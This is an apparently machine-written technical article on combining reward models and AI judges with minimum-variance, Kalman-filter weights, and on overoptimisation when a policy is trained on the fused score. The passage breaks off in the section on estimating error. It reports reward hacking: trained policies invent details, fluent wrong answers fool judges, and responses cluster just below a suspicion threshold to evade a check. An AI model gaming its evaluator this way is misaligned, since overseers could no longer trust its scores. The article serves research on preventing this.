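# Combining Several Reward Models with Error-Covariance Weights, and Why the Method Fails under Optimisation

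## Reward models, their errors, and what happens when a score is optimised

Developers train a reward model to score a language model's responses, as a substitute for human judgement of their quality. People cannot rate every response that a training run produces, so the reward model rates them, and training pushes the language model towards whatever scores well. Many developers have more than one scorer available, including different reward models, general-purpose AI models that act as judges, and automatic checkers such as unit tests. All of these scorers are called evaluators, and the model being trained is usually called the policy.

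One way to merge several evaluators is to take a weighted sum of their scores, where each evaluator's weight depends on how large its errors are and how correlated they are with the others' errors. Kalman filters do the same in weather forecasting when they combine a model's forecast with new observations. The right weights give the merged score the smallest error variance of any weighted sum if the evaluators are unbiased, the variances and covariances of their errors are known, and the responses keep coming from the same distribution. Training a policy against the merged score undermines all three conditions.

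### Training on comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained one for its InstructGPT models. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. OpenAI then took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer, and trained it to read a prompt and a response and output a single number.

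The training rule rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first developed for contests between players. It ties the scores s of two responses to the probability that a labeller prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. Those choices are noisy. For example, InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

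The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and the developer has to set the zero point by hand. OpenAI set it so that responses written by its labellers averaged zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set it so that the untrained policy's responses averaged zero. Because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model could also add a different constant for each prompt and fit the data equally well, as *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out.

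The scale of the scores is also somewhat arbitrary. One point is a unit of log odds among a particular group of labellers, and its size reflects how consistent they were as much as how far apart the responses were. This does not matter for ranking. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model need only preserve the order of true quality, so any increasing transformation of true quality will do. The scale does matter when scores are added together, a problem that *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) discusses. If one evaluator's scores run from 1 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, an unweighted sum mostly reflects the first evaluator's scores.

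### Selecting and training with a score

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for a reward model: picking training data, training a policy, and ranking responses at inference time. Ranking is the simplest use. In best-of-K selection, the system draws K responses from the starting model, called the reference policy, and keeps the one with the highest score.

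Researchers measure how far best-of-K sampling moves the output from the reference policy using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, given here in nats. The standard formula for best-of-K is log K − (K − 1)/K, which gives about 4.5 nats for K = 256 and 10 nats for K = 60,000. Increasing K more than 200-fold therefore only slightly more than doubles the divergence.

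Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, raising the probability of responses that scored well. Even a small research run needs a great many scores. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used 600 training steps with 64 prompts each and eight responses per prompt, which comes to 307,200 scored responses. The usual objective has a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

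maximise: average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

A small β means strong optimisation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution for a prompt x and response y:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(s(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is thus proportional to the reference policy times exp(score/β), and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This follows because writing out the KL term and collecting logarithms turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy π appears only in the second term, which is never positive and is zero exactly when π equals π\*.

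Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two responses, and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. These figures are the same whether the extra point came from quality or from a mistake by the evaluator.

### Offsets and errors

Write q for true quality, which nobody observes directly. The score that evaluator j gives to response y on prompt x is then

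score_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)

Here b_j is an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and e_j is an error that varies with the response. An invented example with two responses shows how their effects differ.

| Response | True quality | Evaluator 1: offset +3, no other error | Evaluator 2: no offset, errors −0.2 and +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

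Evaluator 1 is wrong by three points on both responses but still ranks A first, while Evaluator 2 is wrong by at most 0.6 and ranks B first. An offset of any size shifts all the candidates' scores equally, so it cannot change which one wins. It also cannot change the outcome of penalised training, because a constant b multiplies both every term and Z(x) by exp(b/β), and the factors cancel. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) draws the same conclusion for best-of-K. A proxy equal to true reward plus a constant is badly calibrated, but selecting by it cannot make true reward systematically decline as the number of samples grows.

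A weighted sum with fixed weights is also unaffected by these offsets, since they add up to a single constant for the prompt. But if each reward model has its own offset, the median or minimum of their scores may reflect little more than the differences between offsets, which is why *Helping or Herding?* adds a term to the training objective that pulls the scores of each pair towards zero. Offsets also affect a weighted sum if the weights vary from one response to the next.

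Machine-learning researchers say a reward model has a "length bias" when it overrates long answers. This bias belongs in e_j rather than in the offset, because it varies with the length of the response. A scale error also belongs in e_j. For example, an evaluator that outputs 2q has an error of q, which varies with the response. This error does not change the ranking when the evaluator is used alone, but it will distort a sum of several evaluators' scores.

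### Bias, variance, covariance and correlation

By convention e_j averages zero over the reference policy's responses to each prompt, with any remainder moved into b_j. Suppose that policy has four equally likely responses, and three evaluators F, G and H make these errors on them:

| Response | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

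*Bias* is the average error, which is zero for all three evaluators. If F also added 3 to every score, its bias would be 3. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the errors from their average. It is 1 for F, 2 for G and 1 for H. *Covariance* measures whether two evaluators err together. Because the average errors are zero, it is the mean product of the two evaluators' errors on each response, which is 1 for F and G and 0 for F and H. *Correlation* is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances, and lies between −1 and 1. For F and G it is 1/1.41, or 0.71. The error covariance matrix, Σ, is the table of all these variances and covariances.

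Averaging F with H gives errors of +1, 0, 0 and −1, with a variance of 0.5, half that of either evaluator alone. Averaging F with G gives a variance of 1.25, higher than that of F alone. Whether adding a second evaluator helps therefore depends on the covariance between the two evaluators' errors as well as on how good the second evaluator is.

Each of these numbers also depends on the distribution of responses. Suppose the four responses are equally good and a system keeps one that F scores highest. It will keep response 1 or response 3, and F's error on both is +1. F therefore has a bias of +1 over the selected responses, although it is unbiased over the reference policy's responses.

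### Goodhart's law

The selection effect is one case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for high error, because the score is the sum of the goal and an error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average. Expected quality therefore still rises with the score, but by less than the score does. *On Goodhart's law, with an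 application to value alignment* (2024) finds that this depends on the tails of the distributions, and that score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than quality has.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores leads outside the range where the measure has been checked. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately up to its design limit but too low above it, so its readings become a poor guide to damage in the strongest storms, when accuracy matters most.

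In the *causal* form, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' marks by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example comes from colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

All four forms have counterparts in reward models. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They did not expect to see the adversarial form in their experiments because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak for it. Newer models may be strong enough. Wang and colleagues replaced the training score with a stricter check whenever a response crossed a fixed threshold for suspicion. They found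 a small excess of responses just below the threshold, which they call a first sign that policies learn to evade a rule they can anticipate.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is continued optimisation of a score after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Measuring it requires knowing true quality, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on them. They then optimised against the proxies, using best-of-K and reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

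The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. The gold score followed d(a − c·d) under best-of-K and d(a − c·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and c are fitted constants. The best-of-K curve peaks at d = a/(2c). Larger proxies had a smaller c, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors cannot produce a falling curve, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart.

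More data raises the peak slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In its pure form, this law implies that increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

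The same rise and fall appears with AI judges. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers went on to reach 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A judge that is uniformly too generous cannot explain this, because a fixed bias shifts a curve up or down without changing its shape. The stronger judge's errors could in principle change as the policy changes, so Yang and colleagues also examined the criteria that the training judge wrongly marked as met,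 and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

The gold score does not always fall under optimisation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with β = 0.005, it rose and then stayed roughly level, which they attribute to the KL penalty limiting how far the policy could drift. Even so, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score.

True performance can also fall without rising first. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with no KL penalty, using a frozen AI judge that did not see the correct answers. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy went from having 65% of its answers accepted to 93%, while the share that were correct fell from 61% to 44%. Using the same recipe with correct answers as the reward improved this policy by about five points, so the judge caused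 the drop. Many of the accepted answers were fluent and nearly right. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

### Why use several evaluators

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes a reward system with three kinds of evaluator, each with its own weakness. Hand-written rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Conventional reward models give scores with little variance but are easier to exploit. Generative reward models, which use a language model to write out an assessment, are harder to exploit but give noisier scores.

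Choosing one good judge is also difficult. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same medical grading criteria under five different judges. Scores on a health benchmark ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model, so the choice of judge mattered about as much as whether the model was trained at all. No judge was best across all the benchmark's themes. Testing judges for accuracy beforehand may not identify the best one. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that some less accurate checkpoints of a judge trained better creative-writing models than later, more accurate ones. This result depends on a learned judge's ranking, and a small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

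Reward models with equal accuracy can make different errors. Wang and colleagues matched two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, at 79.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons. The Qwen-based model gave higher scores to confident, specific claims, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. Policies trained against the Llama-based model learned to deflect, leaving 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered and typically explaining how to look the answer up. Combining reward models can dilute errors that differ this much, which is the basis for weighting the models by their error covariance.

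Neither of the two reward models could distinguish true statements from false ones. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both models scored responses that agreed with it about as highly as responses that did not, although the gold score was clearly lower for those that agreed. This is a shared error, meaning one that depends on the response and is the same in every evaluator. A weighted average of the evaluators' scores contains the full error, whatever the weights.

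## Computing minimum-variance weights and their Kalman form

Weighting can reduce only the errors on which the evaluators differ. The best weights are easiest to derive for two evaluators with uncorrelated errors. The rule extends to any number of evaluators and to correlated errors, and a Kalman filter gives the same answer by processing the scores one at a time.

Leave out the offsets, which cannot change a ranking, and put the evaluators on a common scale, so that each score is true quality plus an error: s_j = q + e_j. The fused score of J evaluators is then

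w_1·s_1 + … + w_J·s_J = (w_1 + … + w_J)·q + (w_1·e_1 + … + w_J·e_J)

If the weights add up to one, the fused score equals q plus the weighted sum of the individual errors. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, give another reason for the constraint: if two estimates agree, fusing them should return the same value. The proportions between the weights matter more than their total. Doubling every weight does not change the ranking of responses, and in penalised training it has the same effect as halving β.

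### Two evaluators with uncorrelated errors

Let the error variances be σ_1² and σ_2², and give the second evaluator a weight of w and the first a weight of 1 − w. The variance of the fused error is

V(w) = (1 − w)²·σ_1² + w²·σ_2²

This is a U-shaped curve in w, and its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)·σ_1² + 2w·σ_2² = 0, so w = σ_1² / (σ_1² + σ_2²)

If the variances are 1 and 2, the second evaluator gets a weight of 1/3, and the fused variance is 2/3, a third lower than that of the better evaluator alone. Pei and colleagues point out that discarding the less reliable evaluator is optimal only if its scores carry no information.

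The result is simpler in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. Each evaluator's weight is proportional to its precision, and the precision of the fused score is the sum of the evaluators' precisions. Here that sum is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, which again gives a variance of 2/3. The derivation assumes that the errors have zero covariance, but not that they are independent or normally distributed.

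### Any number of evaluators with uncorrelated errors

With J evaluators, the fused variance is w_1²·σ_1² + … + w_J²·σ_J². Moving a small amount of weight ε from evaluator i to evaluator j changes it by about 2ε(w_j·σ_j² − w_i·σ_i²). At the minimum no such move can help, so w_j·σ_j² must be the same for every evaluator. Together with the constraint that the weights add up to one, this gives the diagonal weights and their fused variance v:

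w_j = (1/σ_j²) / (1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_J²)

v = 1 / (1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_J²)

Suppose three evaluators have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1, 2 and 4. Their precisions are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which sum to 7/4. The weights are therefore 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the fused variance is 4/7, or about 0.57. The table compares these weights with a plain average as evaluators are added.

| Evaluators used | Variance with equal weights | Variance with diagonal weights |
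|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First and second | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Adding the third evaluator makes the plain average slightly worse, because its noise outweighs the benefit of another estimate. But with diagonal weights and known variances, adding an evaluator with uncorrelated errors always lowers the variance.

### Correlated errors

When errors are correlated, the fused variance includes the covariances and becomes wᵀΣw, where w is the column of weights. Write **1** for a column of ones, so that the constraint is **1**ᵀw = 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers finds the minimum by setting the gradient of wᵀΣw − 2μ(**1**ᵀw − 1) to zero, where μ is an unknown constant. This gives Σw = μ**1**, or w = μΣ⁻¹**1**. Choosing μ so that the weights add up to one gives the minimum-variance weights:

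w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

v = 1 / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

If all the covariances are zero, the formula gives the diagonal weights. It works only if Σ is invertible, and Σ is not invertible if one evaluator's error is an exact weighted sum of the others' errors.

The left-hand side of the intermediate equation, Σw = μ**1**, lists the covariance of each evaluator's error with the fused error, so these covariances are all equal at the minimum. If one evaluator's error had a lower covariance with the fused error than another's, shifting some weight from the second evaluator to the first would reduce the variance.

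It also follows that any other weights u that add up to one have a variance of exactly

v + (u − w)ᵀΣ(u − w)

The extra variance therefore grows with the square of the error in the weights, so small errors add little. In the example with variances of 1, 2 and 4, rounding the weights to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 raises the variance only from 0.571 to 0.590.

*Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) cites O'Brien's 1984 theorem that if several unbiased estimates of one number have a known covariance matrix, the general formula gives the linear unbiased combination with the lowest variance. Economists use the same weights to merge several outcomes of an experiment into one index.

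*Low-complexity Fusion Filtering for Continuous-Discrete Systems* (Lee and Shin, 2010) gives the weights for two sensors. For two evaluators whose errors have covariance c, the weight on the first is (σ_2² − c) / (σ_1² + σ_2² − 2c). Evaluators F and G from the previous section had error variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1, so the formula puts all the weight on F. Diagonal weights would put 2/3 on F and 1/3 on G. The diagonal formula would predict a variance of 0.67, but the true variance would be 1.11, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using F alone. With a covariance above 1, G's weight would be negative, which the general formula allows.

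### Adding one score at a time

The same fused score can be built up in steps. Keep a running estimate m with variance P, starting with the first evaluator's score and its error variance. When another score s arrives, with variance R and an error uncorrelated with those before it, update both:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = m + K·(s − m)

new variance = (1 − K)·P

K is the Kalman gain. The running estimate moves a fraction K of the way toward the new score, so it barely changes when K is near zero and nearly equals the new score when K is near one.

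Suppose the three evaluators with variances of 1, 2 and 4 give a response scores of 5, 8 and 2.5.

| Step | New score and its variance | Gain | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the first evaluator | 5 (variance 1) | – | 5 | 1 |
| Add the second | 8 (variance 2) | 1/3 | 6 | 2/3 |
| Add the third | 2.5 (variance 4) | 1/7 | 5.5 | 4/7 |

Applying the weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 directly also gives 5.5, with the same variance of 4/7. Pei and colleagues prove that fusing any number of uncorrelated estimates one at a time gives the same result as fusing them all at once. The order does not matter either, so starting with the third evaluator and finishing with the first also gives 5.5.

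An anchor can be added in the same way. If a human rates this response 4 and the rating has an error variance of 1/2, the gain is 8/15, the estimate falls from 5.5 to 4.7 and the variance falls from 4/7 to 4/15. The innovation is the rating minus the earlier estimate, here −1.5. If the assumed variances are right, innovations should have a variance of 4/7 + 1/2, or about 1.07. Persistently larger innovations suggest that the assumed variances are too small, and forecasters use the size of the innovations to estimate them.

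These steps are the update half of a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. The other half is prediction. A weather filter, for example, runs a forecasting model to carry its latest estimate of the atmosphere forward to the time of the next observations, and increases the variance to allow for errors the model introduces. It then corrects the forecast with the observations and repeats the cycle.

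### From airline passengers to the weather

*The Combination of Forecasts*, a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, was among the first to weight separate forecasts by their past performance. Bates and Granger combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, basing each set's weight on its past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean-square error than either set alone. Forecasters have since often found that a plain average does as well or better when they have to estimate the variances from data.

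Later work used a Kalman filter to combine several models. According to *A multi-model ensemble Kalman filter for data assimilation and forecasting* (Bach and Ghil, 2022), Logutov and colleagues were perhaps the first to study this formulation, and Narayan and colleagues developed it independently. Narayan and colleagues showed that the filter can incorporate the models one at a time, treating each new model's forecast as if it were an observation. This is the calculation in the table above, with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers. However, Narayan and colleagues did not explicitly account for errors in the models themselves, and the filter cannot weight the models correctly without an estimate of those errors.

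Bach and Ghil added such an estimate to an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs many copies of a model from slightly different starting points and uses the spread of the results to estimate the forecast's error covariance. The spread reflects how errors in the starting point grow, but not errors in the model's equations. A bad model can have as narrow a spread as a good one, so a filter that used only the spread would give too much weight to an overconfident model. They therefore added a separate model-error covariance for each model, estimated from the innovations.

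They also proved that the multi-model filter has the lowest variance of any linear unbiased estimator. Their theorem starts from L estimates of an unknown state x, each of the form

estimate_k = G_k·x + e_k

where G_k is a matrix that converts x into the units or grid of estimate k, and P_k is the covariance matrix of the error e_k. The best combination multiplies each estimate by a matrix A_k and adds up the results, where

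A_k = (G_1ᵀP_1⁻¹G_1 + … + G_LᵀP_L⁻¹G_L)⁻¹ · G_kᵀP_k⁻¹

When x is a single number and every G_k is 1, this is the diagonal rule. Observations enter as one more estimate. The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The combination is linear. A median or a rule for discarding outliers falls outside the comparison, and could do better when occasional errors are very large.
- Each G_k is linear and known.
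- Every error averages zero.
- The covariance matrix of each estimate's error is known and has an inverse.
- Errors in different estimates are uncorrelated. This applies to errors in the observations as well as in the models.

Bach and Ghil note that the proof is easy to modify for correlated errors. When the quantity being estimated is a single number, the modified proof gives the general formula with Σ.

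Their working filter only approximates the one in the theorem, because it estimates the covariances and uses nonlinear models. They found that it usually underestimated the error of the combined forecast, and that the problem grew with the number of models. They attribute this to the assumption that the models are unbiased and err independently. To compensate, they inflated the combined covariance, sometimes by a factor of about four.

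### Tests on a simulated atmosphere

Bach and Ghil tested the filter on Lorenz-96, a set of equations that researchers use as a simple model of the atmosphere. Its variables are arranged in a circle, and each is affected by its neighbours and a constant force. The system is chaotic, so small errors in the starting values grow quickly.

The first test had 40 variables. In the simulated truth, the force was 8 on the first ten variables, 10 on the next ten, 12 on the next ten and 14 on the last ten. Each of four forecasting models used one of these values everywhere, so each had the right force for a quarter of the variables. To keep the comparison fair, Bach and Ghil ran 20 copies of each model in the combined forecasts and 80 copies of a model when testing it alone. They ran 10,000 cycles of forecasting and correction and measured the average error over the last 2,000.

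The unweighted combination's forecasts were no better than those of the best single model, and its estimates after correction with observations were worse than those from any of the four models alone. The weighted filter did better than the unweighted combination and every single model on both measures. Its weights are matrices, so it can give a model more weight for some variables than for others. This helps here because each model is right about a different region, and a single weight per model would use that difference less fully.

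Bach and Ghil initially gave all four models the same error covariance and updated the estimates as the filter ran. The weighted filter did worse than the unweighted combination early on and overtook it only as these estimates improved. Learning was slow by design. Each new estimate of a model's error counted for only 0.1% of the running value, so the initial guess still makes up half of that value after about 700 cycles.

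Another test combined two models with different faults. The simulated truth had 20 large-scale variables, each linked to ten small-scale ones that changed about ten times as fast. One model included the small-scale variables but used the wrong force, and the other used the right force but left out the small-scale variables. After correction, the root-mean-square error on the large-scale variables was 0.130 for the first model, 0.182 for the second and 0.115 for the filter that combined them, which is about 12% lower than the better model's error.

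In a third test, one model had an error covariance ten times that of the other. Plain averaging gave a forecast error between those of the two models, but the weighted filter had a lower error than the more accurate model used alone. This agrees with the rule for single numbers that a poor source is worth including if its weight is small enough. These results come from simulations in which the truth followed fixed equations and the filter had thousands of cycles to learn the models' errors.

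### Existing uses for judges and rewards

No published paper appears to use the multi-model Kalman filter to combine reward models, but some work on AI judges and reinforcement learning uses parts of the method.

Diagonal weights are already in use for AI judges. In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) assume that each judge's score varies randomly between queries, with an average equal to the true score. They weight the judges by estimated precision and work out how to divide a fixed budget among them. Their theory implies that all the spending on a given response can go to the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. This relies on errors averaging out when the same judge is queried repeatedly. A typical reward model gives the same score every time, so querying it again repeats the same error. The variances in Σ therefore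 have to measure how errors vary across responses, which repeated queries cannot reveal. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that treating judges as unbiased is an idealisation, and that bias and dependence between judges can matter in practice.

Covariance weights have also been tried on judges. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) used six small language models to grade texts in ten combinations of dataset and rating scale. One of their baselines sets fixed weights from the covariance of the judges' errors on validation data, but it combines the judges' probability distributions over scores by a weighted geometric mean instead of taking a weighted sum of scores. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.304 with equal weights and 0.341 with covariance weights, the same as picking the best single judge for each combination in hindsight. A learned method that chose new weights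 for every text reached 0.383, but its lead over covariance weights was not statistically significant. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78, which left little error that any weighting could remove. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also tried weights based on the inverse of the error-correlation matrix. Both papers concern evaluation, where no policy is being trained on the combined scores.

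Kalman filters appear in reinforcement learning for other purposes. *Kalman Filter Enhanced Group Relative Policy Optimization for Language Model Reasoning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces KRPO, which modifies GRPO, a common training method. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward, the baseline, from each response's reward. KRPO replaces that average with a Kalman filter's running estimate and also divides by the filter's uncertainty. On hard questions from a mathematics dataset, a small Llama model reached 51.9% accuracy with KRPO and 34.0% with GRPO. The rewards came from comparing answers with the correct ones, so there were no reward-model scores to combine.

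Xia and Li (2025), in *K-Score*, apply a similar filter to the returns in two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They argue that the usual running average adapts too slowly as the policy improves, while a filter that allows for drift in the average keeps responding to new data. Their filter tracks a single stream of rewards and changes how it is centred and scaled, but it does not correct errors in how the rewards measure quality.

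Two other papers use Kalman filters to learn a reward function. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) updates the parameters of one reward model as new comparisons arrive. *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) is closer to fusion because it runs several filters in parallel and combines their reward estimates. Its filters learn from rewards from the environment, whereas a language model's true quality is rarely observed. Applying the multi-model filter to trained reward models is therefore a proposal, and the evidence from weather models supports it only as far as the two problems are alike.

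### How well the filter fits reward modelling

Most parts of the filter have a counterpart in reward modelling.

| Part of the filter | Weather forecasting | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperature, wind and so on at each location | True quality q of a response |
| Forecasts | Predictions from several models | Scores from several evaluators |
| Observations | Instrument readings | Anchors, such as human labels |
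| Conversion (G) | Between the models' grids | Between the evaluators' scales |
| Model error | Faults in a model's equations | Faults in what an evaluator rewards |
| Time | Successive forecasts | Successive training steps |

The Kalman filter's way of handling time is a poor fit for scoring responses. Physical laws connect today's weather to tomorrow's, so a weather filter can use its current estimate to predict the next state. No known equation connects the quality of one response to the quality of the next, which may answer an unrelated prompt. Without a prediction step, the filter reduces to its update step, a separate weighted average for each response. The size of each evaluator's errors and biases may change gradually during training, so a filter over time would have to track those instead of quality.

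Reward models also have no ready counterpart to the ensemble. A developer could train several copies of a reward model and measure how much their scores differ, but this would miss any mistake that all the copies learned. Ensemble spread in weather forecasting similarly misses faults in the model's equations, because every ensemble member shares them.

Anchors are scarcer than weather observations, and their errors are less likely to be independent of the evaluators' errors. A thermometer's errors are unrelated to a forecasting model's, but a reward model learns from human comparisons. If labellers overrate confident answers, both the reward model and the human labels used to check it may contain that error, and the filter would then treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

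Another difficulty is that precision weights never reach zero. Bach and Ghil count this as an advantage, since other adaptive methods can exclude useful models, but they note that it may be a drawback when a model is consistently harmful. If an evaluator with an error variance of 100 joins two others with variances of 1 and 2, and their errors are uncorrelated, its weight is only 1/151. But if a policy finds a response that this evaluator overrates by 151 points, the fused score still rises by one point.

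This matters because training on a fused score shifts the policy towards responses that the score overrates, so even a Σ measured accurately on the reference policy's responses can become out of date. In weather forecasting, a model's past errors are a reasonable guide to its next ones, because a forecast of rain does not make rain more likely.

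## Estimating each evaluator's error

The weighting formulas require Σ, but a developer starts with only scores and perhaps some labels. The developer has to put the scores on a common scale, remove the prompt offsets, choose an anchor, estimate Σ and check the estimate's precision. Only some of these steps need labels.

### Putting scores on a common scale

The previous section assumed that every evaluator's score rises by one point when true quality rises by one. Real evaluators differ in this, so each one needs a slope, λ_j:

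score_j(x,y) = λ_j·q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)

Writing the slope λ_j separately removes the scale error from e_j. Dividing the score by λ_j puts it in units of quality and divides the variance of e_j by λ_j².

Without this step, an evaluator that gives every response nearly the same score would get nearly all the weight. Suppose one evaluator has a slope of 1 and a noise variance of 1, while another has a slope of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.04. Weights based on those variances give the second evaluator 96% of the weight. In units of quality, the fused score then has an error variance of 2.12, more than twice that of the first evaluator alone. Dividing the second evaluator's scores by 0.1 raises its noise variance to 4. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the fused error variance falls to 0.8.

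Slopes differ this much in practice. In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026), six judges from six providers scored 499 answers to maths and science questions with known solutions, and their slopes ranged from 0.324 to 0.870. If the judges at the two extremes had equally noisy raw scores, their error variances in units of quality would differ by a factor of seven.

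A common shortcut is to subtract each evaluator's average score and divide by its standard deviation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) does this with calibration data kept separate from the data for training, search and final evaluation. The rescaled evaluators can still have different slopes, because the standard deviation includes noise. If quality has a variance of 1 and two evaluators with slopes of 1 have noise variances of 1 and 3, dividing by the standard deviations changes their slopes to 0.71 and 0.5.

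Regressing each evaluator's scores on labels gives the slopes directly. If noise in the labels is unrelated to the evaluators' errors, it shrinks every estimated slope by the same factor. This leaves the ratios between slopes correct, and the weights depend only on those ratios.

Some evaluators also compress differences at the top or bottom of their range, so no single slope fits. Afrin and Shihab warn that converting scores to ranks does not make them safe to add. They suggest isotonic calibration, which fits a non-decreasing curve from scores to labels. The curve gives the average label at each score, so it is flatter for noisier evaluators and flat for a useless one. The developer still has to check the slopes after calibration.

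Labellers can also supply a scale by answering yes-or-no questions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that when a reward model outputs both an average score and a standard deviation, comparisons alone cannot determine both. Its solution is to set two quality thresholds and ask whether each response exceeds each one. If opinions of a response are normally distributed, the probabilities of a yes at the two thresholds determine their average and standard deviation. For example, if 84% of labellers put a response above 2 and 50% put it above 4, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.

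### Removing prompt offsets

Rescaling an evaluator's scores across a whole dataset does not remove its prompt offsets. These offsets do not affect which response to a prompt scores highest, but they inflate the evaluator's apparent error. If an evaluator's errors have a variance of 1 within each prompt and its offsets have a variance of 3, pooling all the prompts gives a variance of 4, and the evaluator gets too little weight.

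Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels the offset they share. The difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of one, so the developer halves the variance of the differences. With n responses per prompt, the developer can subtract the prompt's average score from each score and divide the sum of squares by n − 1.

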